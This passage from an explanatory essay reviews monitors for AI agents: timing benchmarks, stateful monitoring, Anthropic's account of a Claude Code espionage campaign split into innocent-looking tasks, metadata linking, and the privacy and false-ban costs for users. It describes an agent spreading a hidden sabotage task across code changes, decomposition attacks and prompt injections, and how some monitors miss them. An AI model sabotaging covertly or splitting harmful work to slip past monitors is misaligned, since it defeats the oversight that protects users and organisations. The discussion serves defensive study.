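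Selective memory also seems to help against sabotage by an agent. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that simply received more history missed it, and only a stateful monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

Pramod and colleagues' own benchmark tests whether monitors flag attacks at the right time. A flag gets credit only if it falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that carries out the harmful goal. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, some with decomposition attacks and others with prompt injections, in which a tool's output includes instructions from an attacker. Each transcript covers a single run, so the benchmark doesn't test memory across accounts.

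With false alarms on at most 10% of harmless runs, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 78% to 94% of the decomposition attacks, but only 33% to 50% of the attacks were first flagged inside this window. Most of the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag can still prevent the attack, but it interrupts a user on weak evidence. The 33% to 50% figure is also somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data they used for scoring.

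What a monitor judges can matter more than how much it reads. Two of the monitors read the same full history. The one that judged the intent of the tasks had an AUROC of 0.96 on decomposition attacks but only 0.52 on prompt injections. The one that judged the agent's current action had an AUROC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks and 0.985 on prompt injections. This fits Hu and Wang's finding that a wider view helps only if the monitor examines the right thing.

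### An attack assembled elsewhere

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real attack of this kind. A group that Anthropic identified as Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. The attackers' software split the work into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests.

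Brown and colleagues write that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's report is less specific. It says that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection" and that investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they identified them. The first clue was therefore apparently how long or how intensively the attackers worked, and linking sessions seems to have later revealed the extent of the attack. At its peak, the campaign sent multiple requests per second, which a monitor can detect by counting requests, without judging the content of any task.

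An assembly label would not have helped, because the attackers' software tracked the campaign and combined the results of many sessions. Anthropic could see the tasks but not where their results were combined.

Some operations also use models from several AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps in which Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages from invented users in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and the fraud was "not visible from inside any exchange". Other companies' models suggested replies and made images. No single company had the whole interaction graph, so Anthropic shared its findings with the others.

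Monitors can also link accounts without comparing what their users wrote. To find networks of fraudulent accounts, Anthropic looks for irregular patterns in metadata, which is data about the requests rather than their content. It then tries to attribute each network to one organization instead of banning accounts one at a time. Monitors could use such links to connect parts of an attack whose text has nothing in common.

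### What linking accounts costs users

A monitor can connect two parts of a campaign only if it still has some record of the first when the second arrives, so the retention period limits how slow a campaign it can detect. Keeping 50 fragments or a few entries per cluster is less intrusive than keeping every transcript. But the fragments kept are the ones that looked most suspicious, and because almost all traffic is harmless, most of them will come from innocent people.

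The transcripts may also contain data about people who never chose to use the service. While investigating several AI companies, Anthropic found that they had relayed their own users' conversations to Claude, probably without telling those users. The conversations included names, email addresses and company data, which the investigation exposed to another set of readers.

These problems are smaller when a company monitors its own agents, because it already holds the records and can tell its staff what it reads. Monitoring customers is different, and Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". For most of the models they tested, monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. In a real deployment, such flags would send users' conversations to a reviewer even though the agent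 had refused their requests.

With a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, either the stateful monitor or a standard one has a 52% chance of refusing at least one of a user's 50 harmless conversations, if refusals are independent. But the stateful monitor may refuse a request because of what strangers wrote, which the user can neither see nor explain.

If 200 students in the same security course asked for help with the same exercise, their requests would be similar, mildly suspicious and from different accounts, much like a distributed attack. Brown and colleagues couldn't measure how often this happens with their test traffic, because they used security exercises as the attacks and counted all of them as forbidden, a policy they say they aren't recommending. Metadata can mislead in the same way, since Anthropic found that unrelated organizations often use the same proxy networks.

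There seem to be no figures on wrongly linked users, but figures on all bans give a sense of scale. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, it had banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, about 1.2 million of the bans from the first half of 2026 would be wrong. The actual number is probably much lower, because many of those accounts belonged to people who knew they had broken the rules.

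An operator can reduce the harm to innocent users by limiting the actions it takes based on a link between accounts. Evidence that depends on other people's requests could justify refusing one risky step or asking a person to review the cluster. Banning an account could require evidence from that account itself, such as a request that makes sense only as part of the attack. This rule would let some attackers keep their accounts for longer, but it would also prevent the operator from banning the 200 students.
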